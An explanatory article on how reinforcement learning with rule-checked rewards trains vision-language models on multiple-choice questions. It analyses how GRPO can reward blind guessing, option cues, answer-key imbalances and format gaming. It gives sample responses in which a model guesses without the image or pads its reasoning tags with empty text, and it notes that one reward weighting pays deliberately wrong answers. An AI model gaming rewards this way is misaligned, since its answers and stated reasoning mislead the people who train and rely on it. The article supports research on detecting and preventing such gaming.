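# Guessing and format gaming when vision-language models are trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions

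## How a vision-language model is rewarded for answering multiple-choice questions

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and writes text in reply. After initial training on large collections of such material, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program scores each answer, and the scores determine how the model is updated. Many training sets for this stage use answers that are a letter from a list of options, a yes or no, or a short word or number, because a program can easily compare these with a stored answer. The program does not check how the model arrived at its answer. A model can therefore earn reward by guessing, or by writing text that has the required layout but no useful content, and training can reinforce both behaviors.

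*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method trains a second network, the reward model, on people's preferences between responses and uses it to score the model's responses. RLVR keeps the training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which may be a few lines of code when the question has a known answer. The method barely changes for vision-language models. According to *HopChain* (2026), the main difference is that the model receives an image along with the question.

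### One question through one training step

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a shopfront and the question "What is leaning against the wall to the right of the door?" The options are (A) a ladder, (B) a bicycle, (C) a broom and (D) a surfboard, and the stored answer is B. The prompt also tells the model how to lay out its response. The usual layout comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek-AI's account of how it trained a text-only reasoning model. The reasoning goes between an opening and a closing "think" tag, and the final answer goes between a pair of "answer" tags. The text between the think tags is the reasoning trace. A good response to the shopfront question might look like this:

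> *Between the think tags:* The door is in the middle of the photograph. To its right a bicycle with a basket leans against the brick wall. Nothing else touches the wall on that side.
>
> *Between the answer tags:* B

During training, the model writes several responses, called rollouts, to the same question. Rollouts differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its own probabilities. Eight rollouts per question is a common choice in visual work, used by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* and by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *VAttnPO*. The text-only *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.

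A program then extracts the letter from each rollout, and how thoroughly it searches varies from run to run. Zheng and colleagues' scorer checks the answer tags, then the last boxed expression, then the whole response. The parser of Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, has similar fallbacks but accepts only letters among the question's options. *ARS-VLM* (2026) is stricter and gives zero to any response without a closed box. In *VideoGym* (2026), a response counts as wrong unless the program finds exactly one option in it, so a model can't get credit by naming every letter.

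The accuracy reward is 1 if the letter matches the stored answer and 0 if it does not. A format reward is added if the response puts its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* added the two rewards at equal weight, and Zhou and colleagues did the same, with one point for each. Other runs give format far less weight. Zheng and colleagues, for example, weight it 0.1 against 0.9 for accuracy. With one point for each, eight rollouts on the shopfront question could score as follows.

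| Rollout | Answer | Tags present | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | think and answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.13 |
| 2 | A | think and answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 3 | B | think and answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.13 |
| 4 | D | think and answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 5 | B | answer only | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 6 | C | think and answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 7 | B | think and answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.13 |
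| 8 | "B or D" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.89 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most of the visual work has taken over. Older algorithms train an extra network to predict how much reward a question should bring. GRPO uses the other rollouts on the same question as the yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

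$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.66, so a rollout with reward 2 gets an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.66, or about +1.13. Rollout 5 has the right answer but gets the same negative advantage as the rollouts with wrong answers in the right layout, because the answer and the layout are weighted equally.

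The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Standard GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole response, so every sentence of rollout 1's reasoning trace gets the same advantage as the letter B. Two terms in the objective restrain the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it is too far from its value when the model wrote the rollout (in Zheng and colleagues' run, outside 0.8 to 1.2 times that value). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen reference copy, usually the model from before this stage of training.

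The advantage depends on differences in reward within the group, so a question on which all eight rollouts score the same contributes no advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. The same is true of each part of the reward. If all eight rollouts have their tags in place, the format point raises every reward and the mean equally, so it cancels. When all eight are wrong and only some have their tags, the rewards differ only in the format point, and the model can learn only formatting from that group.

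### Why so much visual training data is multiple choice

*Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Video-R1-260k, a collection of 263,071 image and video questions for reinforcement learning, and later projects have reused it. Zheng and colleagues filtered it for multiple-choice questions and kept 168,769, or 64 percent. The training data for *Visionary-R1* (2025) is more mixed. Six of its eleven source datasets are multiple choice, and they contain about 115,000 of the 272,600 questions.

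Feng and colleagues chose mostly multiple-choice and numerical questions so that simple rules could compute an accurate reward, and *AdaTooler-V* (2025) gives the same reason for its own set of about 300,000 questions. For a multiple-choice question, the rule only has to check whether the letter matches the stored answer. For free-form questions, Feng and colleagues used ROUGE scores, which measure the overlap in wording between the response and the stored answer and can mark down a correct answer in unexpected words. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) matches letters, numbers and formulas by rule but sends answers to open questions to GPT-4o-mini. This requires a call to a second model for every such rollout, and that model can be wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, on the ground that a model under long training learns to exploit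 their faults.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* that labels are also easy to obtain. In some cases, nobody has to write them. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, built 50,269 training questions automatically from videos of people working in their kitchens. The model sees the video up to a certain moment and must pick what the person does next. The right option is the action that came next in the uncut video, and the wrong options are other actions from the same video. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* describes a pipeline that turned figures and captions from the biomedical literature into 13,087 multiple-choice questions, with one model writing the questions and another screening them.

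Some developers convert other material into multiple-choice questions because a rule can check the answers. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended text tasks into a choice between two responses, A and B. Conversion can introduce errors into the answer key. Sadhu and Cooper's early training data came from CLEVRER, a set of questions about colliding objects in synthetic videos. Some of those questions have several true options, but their converter stored only the letter of the last one. A model that chose another true option would have scored zero, and an exact comparison with the stored letter would not reveal the error. Their later experiment used only questions with a single correct choice.

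A multiple-choice question is easy to check because it has few possible answers, and so do many questions without printed options. Yes-or-no and left-or-right questions have two. So do the depth questions Zhou and colleagues trained on, such as whether the box or the desk is closer to the camera, and the questions Sadhu and Cooper included about whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. Colour questions have perhaps a dozen common answers, and for a banana or a fire engine one colour is far more likely than the rest. Counts have no upper limit in principle, but if most pictures in a training set show two to five people, a model that has learned this range has only a few numbers to choose between. In all these cases, faulty reasoning is more likely to reach the stored answer than it would be if the answer could be anything, as *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues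 for lettered options. The expected reward for a guess depends on the number of possible answers and how evenly they are distributed.

### Guessing and format gaming

Guessing means giving an answer that the image did not determine. The model may pick an option at random, or it may follow an option cue, which is anything in the options (their position, their wording, an implausible wrong option) that points to the right one without the image. Here is a response to the shopfront question that does the latter:

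> *Between the think tags:* The options are a ladder, a bicycle, a broom and a surfboard. People often leave bicycles outside shops, and a surfboard would be out of place in a street. A bicycle is the most likely.
>
> *Between the answer tags:* B

It earns both points, as did the response that described the basket and the brick wall, and it would have had the same advantage of +1.13 in the group above. The model could have written it even if the picture had been blank. A model can also reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones for bad reasons. Liu, Li and colleagues give an example in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, where a response with faulty eliminations ends in the correct letter and receives a positive reward. A correct final answer that the reasoning trace does not support is a lucky answer.

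Format gaming means earning reward through the layout or length of a response without doing the task better. In its simplest form the model fills the think tags with a sentence that would suit any question:

> *Between the think tags:* To answer this question, I will examine the image carefully, compare it with each of the options and select the one that matches best.
>
> *Between the answer tags:* B

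This also earns two points. The model gets the format point even though its reasoning trace contains no reasoning. Zhou and colleagues print a response from one of their trained models to the question about the box and the desk, in which the whole trace is a plan to "measure the distance from the camera to each object", and the answer follows at once with nothing measured. Recognising a bicycle takes no chain of argument, so the model may well have earned the accuracy point by reading the answer off the photograph, and added the sentence only because the format required one. It may also have guessed. The reward is 2 in both cases, and nobody can tell from the response which one happened.

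*MIRL* (2026) defines the task reward as 1 if the answer extracted from the response equals the stored one and 0 otherwise. In its formulas, the image is an input to the model's response but not to the reward, which compares two short strings. The extraction step discards the reasoning trace, and the format check tests only for the tags around it. Even if the program kept the trace, it would have no reference explanation to compare it with in the training set that Zheng and colleagues prepared, where every stored target is a single letter between answer tags. The reward therefore contains no information about whether the model used the image or whether its reasoning contributed to the answer.

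*DeepSeek-R1* deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained so that the model could find its own methods. This choice is easier to defend for a competition mathematics problem, where a wrong argument seldom ends in the right number, than for a question with four options. Because the single advantage covers the whole response, the update can err in two ways, which Huang and colleagues describe. It makes flawed reasoning that ends in the right letter more likely, and sound reasoning that ends in the wrong letter less likely.

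## What a guess earns, and what other scoring rules would change

A model that picks blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the accuracy reward pays it 0.25 per question on average. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* separates this income from what the model earns by reasoning. A rollout earns the reward either because sound reasoning led to the right option or because the model landed on it despite flawed reasoning. When the reasoning is flawed, the probability of the right option is

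$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options and λ is the probability that the model guesses at random. Otherwise the model follows a systematic preference, such as avoiding options that look implausible, which picks the right option with probability s.

A model that solves 40 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest (λ = 1) scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. Lucky guesses account for 0.15 of that score, or 27 percent of the rewarded rollouts. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of options, and its last column gives the probability that at least one of eight blind guesses at a question is correct.

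| Options | Score with 40% solved | Lucky share of rewarded rollouts | Eight blind guesses include a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | 90% |
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 77% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% | 57% |

If all the guesses are blind, the share of solved questions is (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), so a score of 0.55 with four options means the model solved 40 percent. If cues in the options help the model guess, this formula overestimates the solved share. Suppose the model still solves 40 percent, but in half of its failures it follows a preference that finds the right option 60 percent of the time, and it guesses blindly in the other half. It then scores 0.655, the formula gives a solved share of 54 percent, and 39 percent of the rewarded rollouts are lucky. Going from four options to ten while the cue stays equally good lowers the lucky share only to 34 percent, because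 more options reduce λ/n but not s. This is consistent with the paper's training runs, in which the quality of the wrong options mattered more than their number.

### A lucky answer inside a group

GRPO learns from differences in reward, and blind guessing creates them. If a share h of the rollouts is right and all rollouts earn the same format points, each right rollout has an advantage of √((1−h)/h) and each wrong one −√(h/(1−h)). When one of eight rollouts is right, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38 (with the population standard deviation, as in the shopfront example). When six of the eight are right, each right rollout gets only about +0.58. The update therefore reinforces each right rollout more strongly when right answers are rarer in the group, and on a four-option question a rare right answer is often luck.

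The 27 percent figure can understate how much lucky guesses affect training. Suppose the model always solves the 40 percent of questions it can solve and always guesses on the rest. The solved questions give no advantage, so the whole accuracy signal comes from the guessed ones. On many questions, a real model reasons soundly in some rollouts and guesses in others. But the accuracy signal still comes only from questions it hasn't mastered, including those it can only guess at.

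### Which guesses training reinforces

A large advantage on a lucky rollout does not necessarily teach the model anything lasting. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the correct rollout's advantage of +2.65 and the other seven advantages of −0.38 add up to zero. A phrase that appears regardless of whether the answer is correct is equally likely to be in any of the eight rollouts, so the expected push on it is also zero. These pushes average out over many questions, but they add noise to every update, which makes the weaker signal from sound reasoning harder to learn from.

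The same reasoning applies to letters. Take a model that ignores the question and picks letter j with probability p_j, and a training set in which letter j is the stored answer to a share q_j of the questions. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected push on the letter's logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) is

$$p_j\Big(q_j - \sum_k q_k\,p_k\Big)$$

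The sum is the model's average reward. If the four letters are equally common in the answer key, q_j and the sum are both 0.25, and the expected push on every letter is zero, however often the model picks each one. If B is instead the stored answer to 40 percent of the questions and each other letter to 20 percent, a model that picks the letters evenly still earns 0.25, but the push on B is positive and the pushes on the others are negative. Always answering B earns 0.40, and the model can learn to do this without using the image.

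Training reinforces the use of option cues in the same way. Suppose the longest option is right in 40 percent of the questions, and in each group four rollouts choose the longest option while four guess blindly. The first four earn 0.40 on average and the others 0.25, so training makes the model more likely to choose the longest option, although it never learns why an answer was right.

When training repeats a question, the model can also memorise an answer it first reached by a lucky guess, because the stored answer never changes and the same choice is rewarded each time. Some runs repeat their questions many times. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026), for example, trained for 15 epochs on 12,000 visual questions.

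### Short answers with an uneven distribution

The same formula applies to questions without printed options, with answers in place of letters. Suppose a training set asks how many people are in each picture, and the stored answers are "one" for 5 percent of the pictures, "two" for 35, "three" for 30, "four" for 20 and "five" for 10. A model that guesses evenly among the five numbers earns 0.20 on average. A model that has learned the distribution and guesses in proportion to it earns the sum of the squared shares, about 0.27. A model that always answers "two" earns 0.35, more than the 0.25 from a blind guess among four options.

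If the model starts by giving each answer equally often, the push favours "two" and, less strongly, "three". Once the average reward rises past 0.30, the push on "three" turns negative too. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare correct answers, which can slow this process or stop it at a mixture of answers. If all eight rollouts answer "two", they get the same score as each other on any given picture, so the accuracy reward provides no training signal towards counting, and can't provide one until some rollout gives a different number.

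Answer keys written by professionals can be uneven as well. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, studied Vietnam's school-leaving examination, which includes questions made up of four true-or-false statements. The pattern true, true, false, false was correct for 14.5 percent of these questions, compared with the 6.25 percent expected if all sixteen possible patterns were equally common. A model could give that pattern every time, and a fixed answer to the ordinary multiple-choice questions, without reading any of the questions.

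In the same examination, a candidate who judges all four statements correctly gets 1 point, and one who judges three, two or one correctly gets 0.50, 0.25 or 0.10. With this partial credit, a guesser who tosses a coin for each statement gets full marks only one time in 16 but averages 0.306 points, more than the 0.25 for a guess among four options. In GRPO, partial credit would also make rewards differ within nearly every group of eight guesses. If only a fully correct answer were rewarded, 60 percent of such groups would contain none, so they would provide no accuracy signal from lucky guesses.

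### Penalties for wrong answers

Another way to discourage guessing is to pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for "not sure" and −c for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer, a blind guess among four options has an expected score of zero. A penalty of 1 raises the confidence threshold for answering to 0.5, so a coin toss on a yes-or-no question still scores as much on average as "not sure". The same is true when a model has narrowed four options to two, for good reasons or bad, and guesses between them. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 0.75.

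If no rollout says "not sure", GRPO cancels the penalty for wrong answers. With x equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of c, the reward is (1 + c)x − c. Subtracting the group mean removes the −c, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + c. A single right answer among eight rollouts therefore gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the penalty is 0, 1 or 100 points. The penalty can still matter if the reward has other parts, such as a format point, because it widens the gap between right and wrong answers relative to those parts. In versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean, the penalty makes the accuracy updates larger but does not change which rollouts they reinforce.

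The penalty for a wrong answer has an effect when there is a third possible outcome besides right and wrong. In the group below, one rollout is right, four are wrong and three answer "not sure".

| Penalty c | Advantage, right | Advantage, "not sure" | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.44 | +0.83 | −0.98 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "not sure" as strongly as a wrong answer. Adding the penalty makes training encourage "not sure" in this group. The right answer still has the largest advantage, even if it was a guess, so a model can learn to answer "not sure" only from the combined effect of many groups, including those in which no guess was right.

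### Adding "I'm not sure" after training

A reward can favour "not sure" only if that answer appears in the rollouts, and models trained on accuracy alone seldom choose it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026) added an "I'm not sure" option to the questions of five spatial-reasoning benchmarks and told the models to choose it if they were unsure. They tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. On the ordinary questions, the average abstention rate ranged from 0.6 percent for Vision-R1 to 8.1 percent for ViGoRL-Spatial. Average accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.9 points.

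The models also rarely chose the new option to abstain when the researchers put a false caption before the question. Abstention ranged from 0.3 to 9.9 percent, and accuracy was 0.4 to 3.6 points lower than with the same caption and no extra option. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models made errors because the caption misled them, not because they were unsure and had to pick an answer. Adding the option to the prompt was not enough to make these models abstain often, but the comparison includes only tuned models, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning made them less likely to abstain.

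### Training with a three-way reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards for text-only models answering factual questions, both under GRPO. The two-way reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The three-way reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group has two rollouts, one wrong and one abstaining, the two-way reward gives both −1, so both have an advantage of zero. Under the three-way reward, the abstaining rollout has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.

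Under the two-way reward, abstention soon fell almost to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents, the averages over four benchmarks were as follows:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and removed two thirds of the wrong answers. Open factual questions are a favourable case, though, because a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right. On multiple-choice questions, some of the lost right answers would be lucky guesses, so measured accuracy could fall without the model losing any ability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest text-only equivalent, a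 three-way reward on four-option medical questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. It instead varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate among the attempts in the group. A simpler adjustment is to keep +1 and −1 and add a fixed reward a for abstaining, which moves the threshold to (1 + a)/2. A reward of 0.5 for "not sure" would raise the threshold to 75 percent confidence.

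Too strong an incentive to abstain can teach the model to stop answering. *KARL* (2026) describes one way this can happen, which it calls an "abstention trap". Early in training on hard open questions, many groups contain only wrong and abstaining rollouts. These groups all favour abstaining, so the model may stop answering before it has found any right answers. Multiple-choice questions should be less prone to this, since four blind guesses among four options include a hit 68 percent of the time. But these hits are lucky, so the same groups also reward guessing. UCPO, a method described in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), gives every rollout in a group zero advantage unless the group contains both a right and a wrong answer, so the groups that cause the trap no longer favour abstaining.

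Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that abstaining can spread from hard questions to easy ones. They trained a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture in which answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

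The KL penalty did not get the model to answer again. Once the probability of answering is close to zero, the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty shrink with it, because both act through the same choice between answering and abstaining. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates. The average reward is a poor warning sign because it rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. Measuring how often the model abstains on questions it is known to solve would reveal the problem immediately.

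Whether a training set carries this risk depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model that scores 55 percent on four-option questions answers everything, it earns 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10 per question at a penalty of 1, but 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80 at a penalty of 3. The second result meets Che and colleagues' condition for collapse. They note that TruthRL and TIAR, which report no such collapse, both used a penalty of 1.

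GRPO can also change the confidence threshold the developer intended. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, because normalisation removes the size of the only nonzero reward in the group. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 and the threshold moves to 0.5. A developer who chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 0.82 would then be training the model to answer at a confidence of only 0.6.

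### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user or a later program to decide which answers to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train text-only models this way with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

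$$x - (q - x)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A blind guess among four options earns 0.0625 on average if the model states 25 percent confidence, and −0.50 if it states 100 percent.

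A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, reached 62.1 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 percent under the ordinary reward. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary reward. On six other datasets, ordinary training raised this error slightly, from 0.40 in the base model to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

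Under GRPO, this reward teaches the model about confidence only when rollouts in the same group state different confidence levels. If all eight state 25 percent, there are again only two possible rewards, and a single correct answer gets the same +2.65 advantage as before. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model can learn only from confidence values it already produces, so one that nearly always claims 90 percent can learn little about confidence from the reward.

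A model can be perfectly calibrated on visual questions without looking at the image. If choosing options by a cue in their wording is right 60 percent of the time, a model that does this and states 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues tested how far confidence depended on the picture by removing the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B before training, the same model trained with RLCR, and their own method.

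| Model | Accuracy, 13 benchmarks | Calibration error, 13 benchmarks | Confidence with image | Confidence without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| *VL-Calibration* | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.834 | 0.218 |

RLCR greatly improved the model's calibration on ordinary questions, but its stated confidence still averaged 53 percent when it was given no image. Xiao and colleagues' method has the model give separate confidence values for its perception of the image and its reasoning. To train the visual confidence without labels, they hide 80 percent of the image and measure how much the model's predictions for its description change. They treat a large change, together with low uncertainty about the words of the description, as a sign that the description was based on the image. Asking for two confidence values without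 this training signal brought almost no improvement over RLCR.

Their reward, however, gives calibration a weight of 2 and accuracy a weight of 1. Leaving aside the separate term for visual confidence, an honest blind guess among four options then earns 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half, it could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Accuracy rose in their runs, which suggests that the model did not generally do this. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration, which removes the incentive.

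*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence reward with abstention. Much of its evaluation uses POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Ordinary GRPO raised the main model, InternVL3-8B, from 85.2 to 90.9 on overall POPE F1, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. But it also raised the calibration error on the benchmark's hardest split from 0.175 to 0.272. With the full method, the F1 score was 92.4 and the error was 0.085. Without the calibration reward, the error was 0.268, while the score was only 0.6 points lower.

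Their abstention reward needs no labels for unanswerable questions. If most rollouts in a group are wrong and fewer than 40 percent are right, the program treats the question as uncertain and rewards "I am not sure" with 0.25 after weighting. On any other question, that reply loses 0.15. With the Brier term alone, a blind guess with honestly stated confidence also earns 0.25 on average on a yes-or-no question, so abstaining can at best match it. With four options the guess earns only 0.0625, so abstaining is clearly better when the program treats the question as uncertain. Consistent with this, removing the abstention reward barely changed the POPE score (92.4 to 92.3) but lowered the score on MMHal-Bench, a benchmark with open questions, from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the many MMHal-Bench prompts for which "unknown" is a proper answer.

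### When the image settles only part of the question

Low accuracy within a group may mean that the picture is ambiguous or that the model misread a clear one, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. *HumblePRM* (2026) tested whether a reward on the final decision can teach a vision-language model to recognise ambiguity. On 931 questions about ambiguous images, the untrained model declined to answer, citing insufficient visual evidence, in 48.7 percent of cases. Training with a reward on the final decision left the figure at 48.3 percent, and training with a reward for each reasoning step raised it to 61.6 percent. The two kinds of training worked about equally well on questions with clear images.

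If labels allow a model only to answer or refuse, they can make it too cautious, even when they correctly mark where evidence is missing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, collected 1,721 questions about short videos and sorted them into three kinds. Answerable questions are settled by the video, guessable ones can be narrowed down using clues in it, and unanswerable ones have nothing to do with it. In one guessable example, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside a finished stretch. The clip doesn't show what he will do next, but the finished floor makes some answers much more likely than others. When simply asked for an answer, none of the ten models they tested made an appropriate, openly uncertain guess on more than 3.3 percent of the guessable questions.

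They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B twice on 546 new questions. This training was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce written replies, with no reward or sampled rollouts. The two training sets differed only in the replies to the 147 guessable questions. The refusal-aware set gave these the same refusal as the unanswerable questions, and the guess-aware set gave them a guess with its reason, in the form "Probably X, because C". In the test, the prompt allowed an answer, a hedged guess or a refusal.

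| Model | Appropriate guesses on guessable questions | Refusals on guessable questions | Refusals on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.6% | 51.3% | 2.7% |
| Refusal-aware | 0.0% | 91.6% | 15.7% |
| Guess-aware | 40.4% | 30.8% | 2.1% |

Guess-aware training also helped on first-person videos from a source not in the training set, where appropriate guesses rose from 1.6 to 41.5 percent. But the model began hedging on some answerable questions, and its share of correct definite answers fell from 89.3 to 84.4 percent.

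Nobody has shown that a reward would produce the same behaviour, and a three-way reward has no obvious way to score a hedged guess. The scorer would have to treat "probably a bicycle" either as an answer, which gets the full penalty if it is wrong, or as an abstention, which earns nothing even if the guess is right. A confidence reward can score a hedged guess according to how often such guesses are right, but the scorer would also have to read the model's stated reason to give credit for the clue behind the guess.

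## Testing how much the questions give away

To find out how much a set of questions gives away, a developer can remove part of each question and see how often a model still picks the stored answer. For example, a model that picks "a bicycle" without seeing the shopfront photograph must have used something else. These tests work on training questions before a run and on benchmarks after it. This section orders them roughly by how much work they take, starting with counting letters in the answer key and ending with repeating the training run without images.

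The prompt layout and the scoring should stay the same from one test to the next. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues wrote the same questions in 48 layouts that differed only in the option labels and the punctuation around them (*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, 2025). Across these layouts, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V*Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution images, ranged from 72.7 to 81.7 percent.

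The answer parser can cause larger errors. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, removed the videos from QBench-Video, a video-quality benchmark. The official scorer gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3 percent, and a more permissive parser gave the same responses 50.8 percent. Most answers were letters in brackets, which the official scorer rejects. Chance is 37.3 percent, so the official score would have hidden how well the model did without the video.

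To compare question sets with different numbers of options, a developer can convert each score to chance-corrected accuracy, (A − c) / (1 − c), where A is the accuracy and c is the average chance that a blind guess is right. This is the same formula used earlier for the share of solved questions. A score of 55 percent on four-option questions becomes 40 percent. On QBench-Video, which mixes questions with different numbers of options, a score of 40 percent becomes 4 percent.

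### Fixed answers and simple rules

The first test gives the same letter to every question. It needs only the answer key, and it measures how unevenly the right answers are spread over the letters. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, ran it on 1,000 four-option questions about tasks such as operating a phone or controlling a robot. Always answering A scored 28 percent, B 27, C 23 and D 22. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-scoring of the 22 models they tested, also scored 28 percent, so it did no better than always answering A. They conclude that all 22 models beat chance because they compare the scores with the four letters' average of 25 percent.

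With 1,000 questions, the share of correct answers that fall on a given letter varies by about 1.4 percentage points through sampling alone, so a share of 28 percent is only mildly suspicious. In a training set of 100,000 questions, the variation is about 0.14 points, so a letter that is correct 28 percent of the time would be a real cue. Training would reinforce choosing that letter unless the developer shuffled the options.

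Even when correct answers are spread evenly across the option letters, some answers can be correct more often than others. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) contains questions about simulated videos, some with altered physics such as upward gravity. One kind of question asks whether an object is higher, lower or at about the same height after a set time. Always answering "same height" scored 47.1 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.5 percent with the video frames. On questions that ask for a number, giving the same number for every question from a template scored 58.4 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers chose these rules after looking at the answer key, which a model taking the benchmark cannot see. During training, however, the reward reveals which answers are correct, so a model could learn such rules.

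A short program can also look for cues in the wording. Piercy and colleagues tried five rules: pick the longest option, the shortest, the one most like the others, the one least like them, or the one that shares the most words with the question. On each of six video benchmarks, the best rule beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. If one of these rules does as well on a training set, the developer knows which cue to remove. The rules can't detect cues that depend on meaning, such as a surfboard being out of place outside a shop.

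### The options without the question or the image

A model can use the meaning of the answer options as a cue. In the options-only test, it is given options such as "a ladder, a bicycle, a broom, a surfboard" and must choose one without the question or the photograph. A score above chance must come from the options themselves or from the item having appeared in earlier training.

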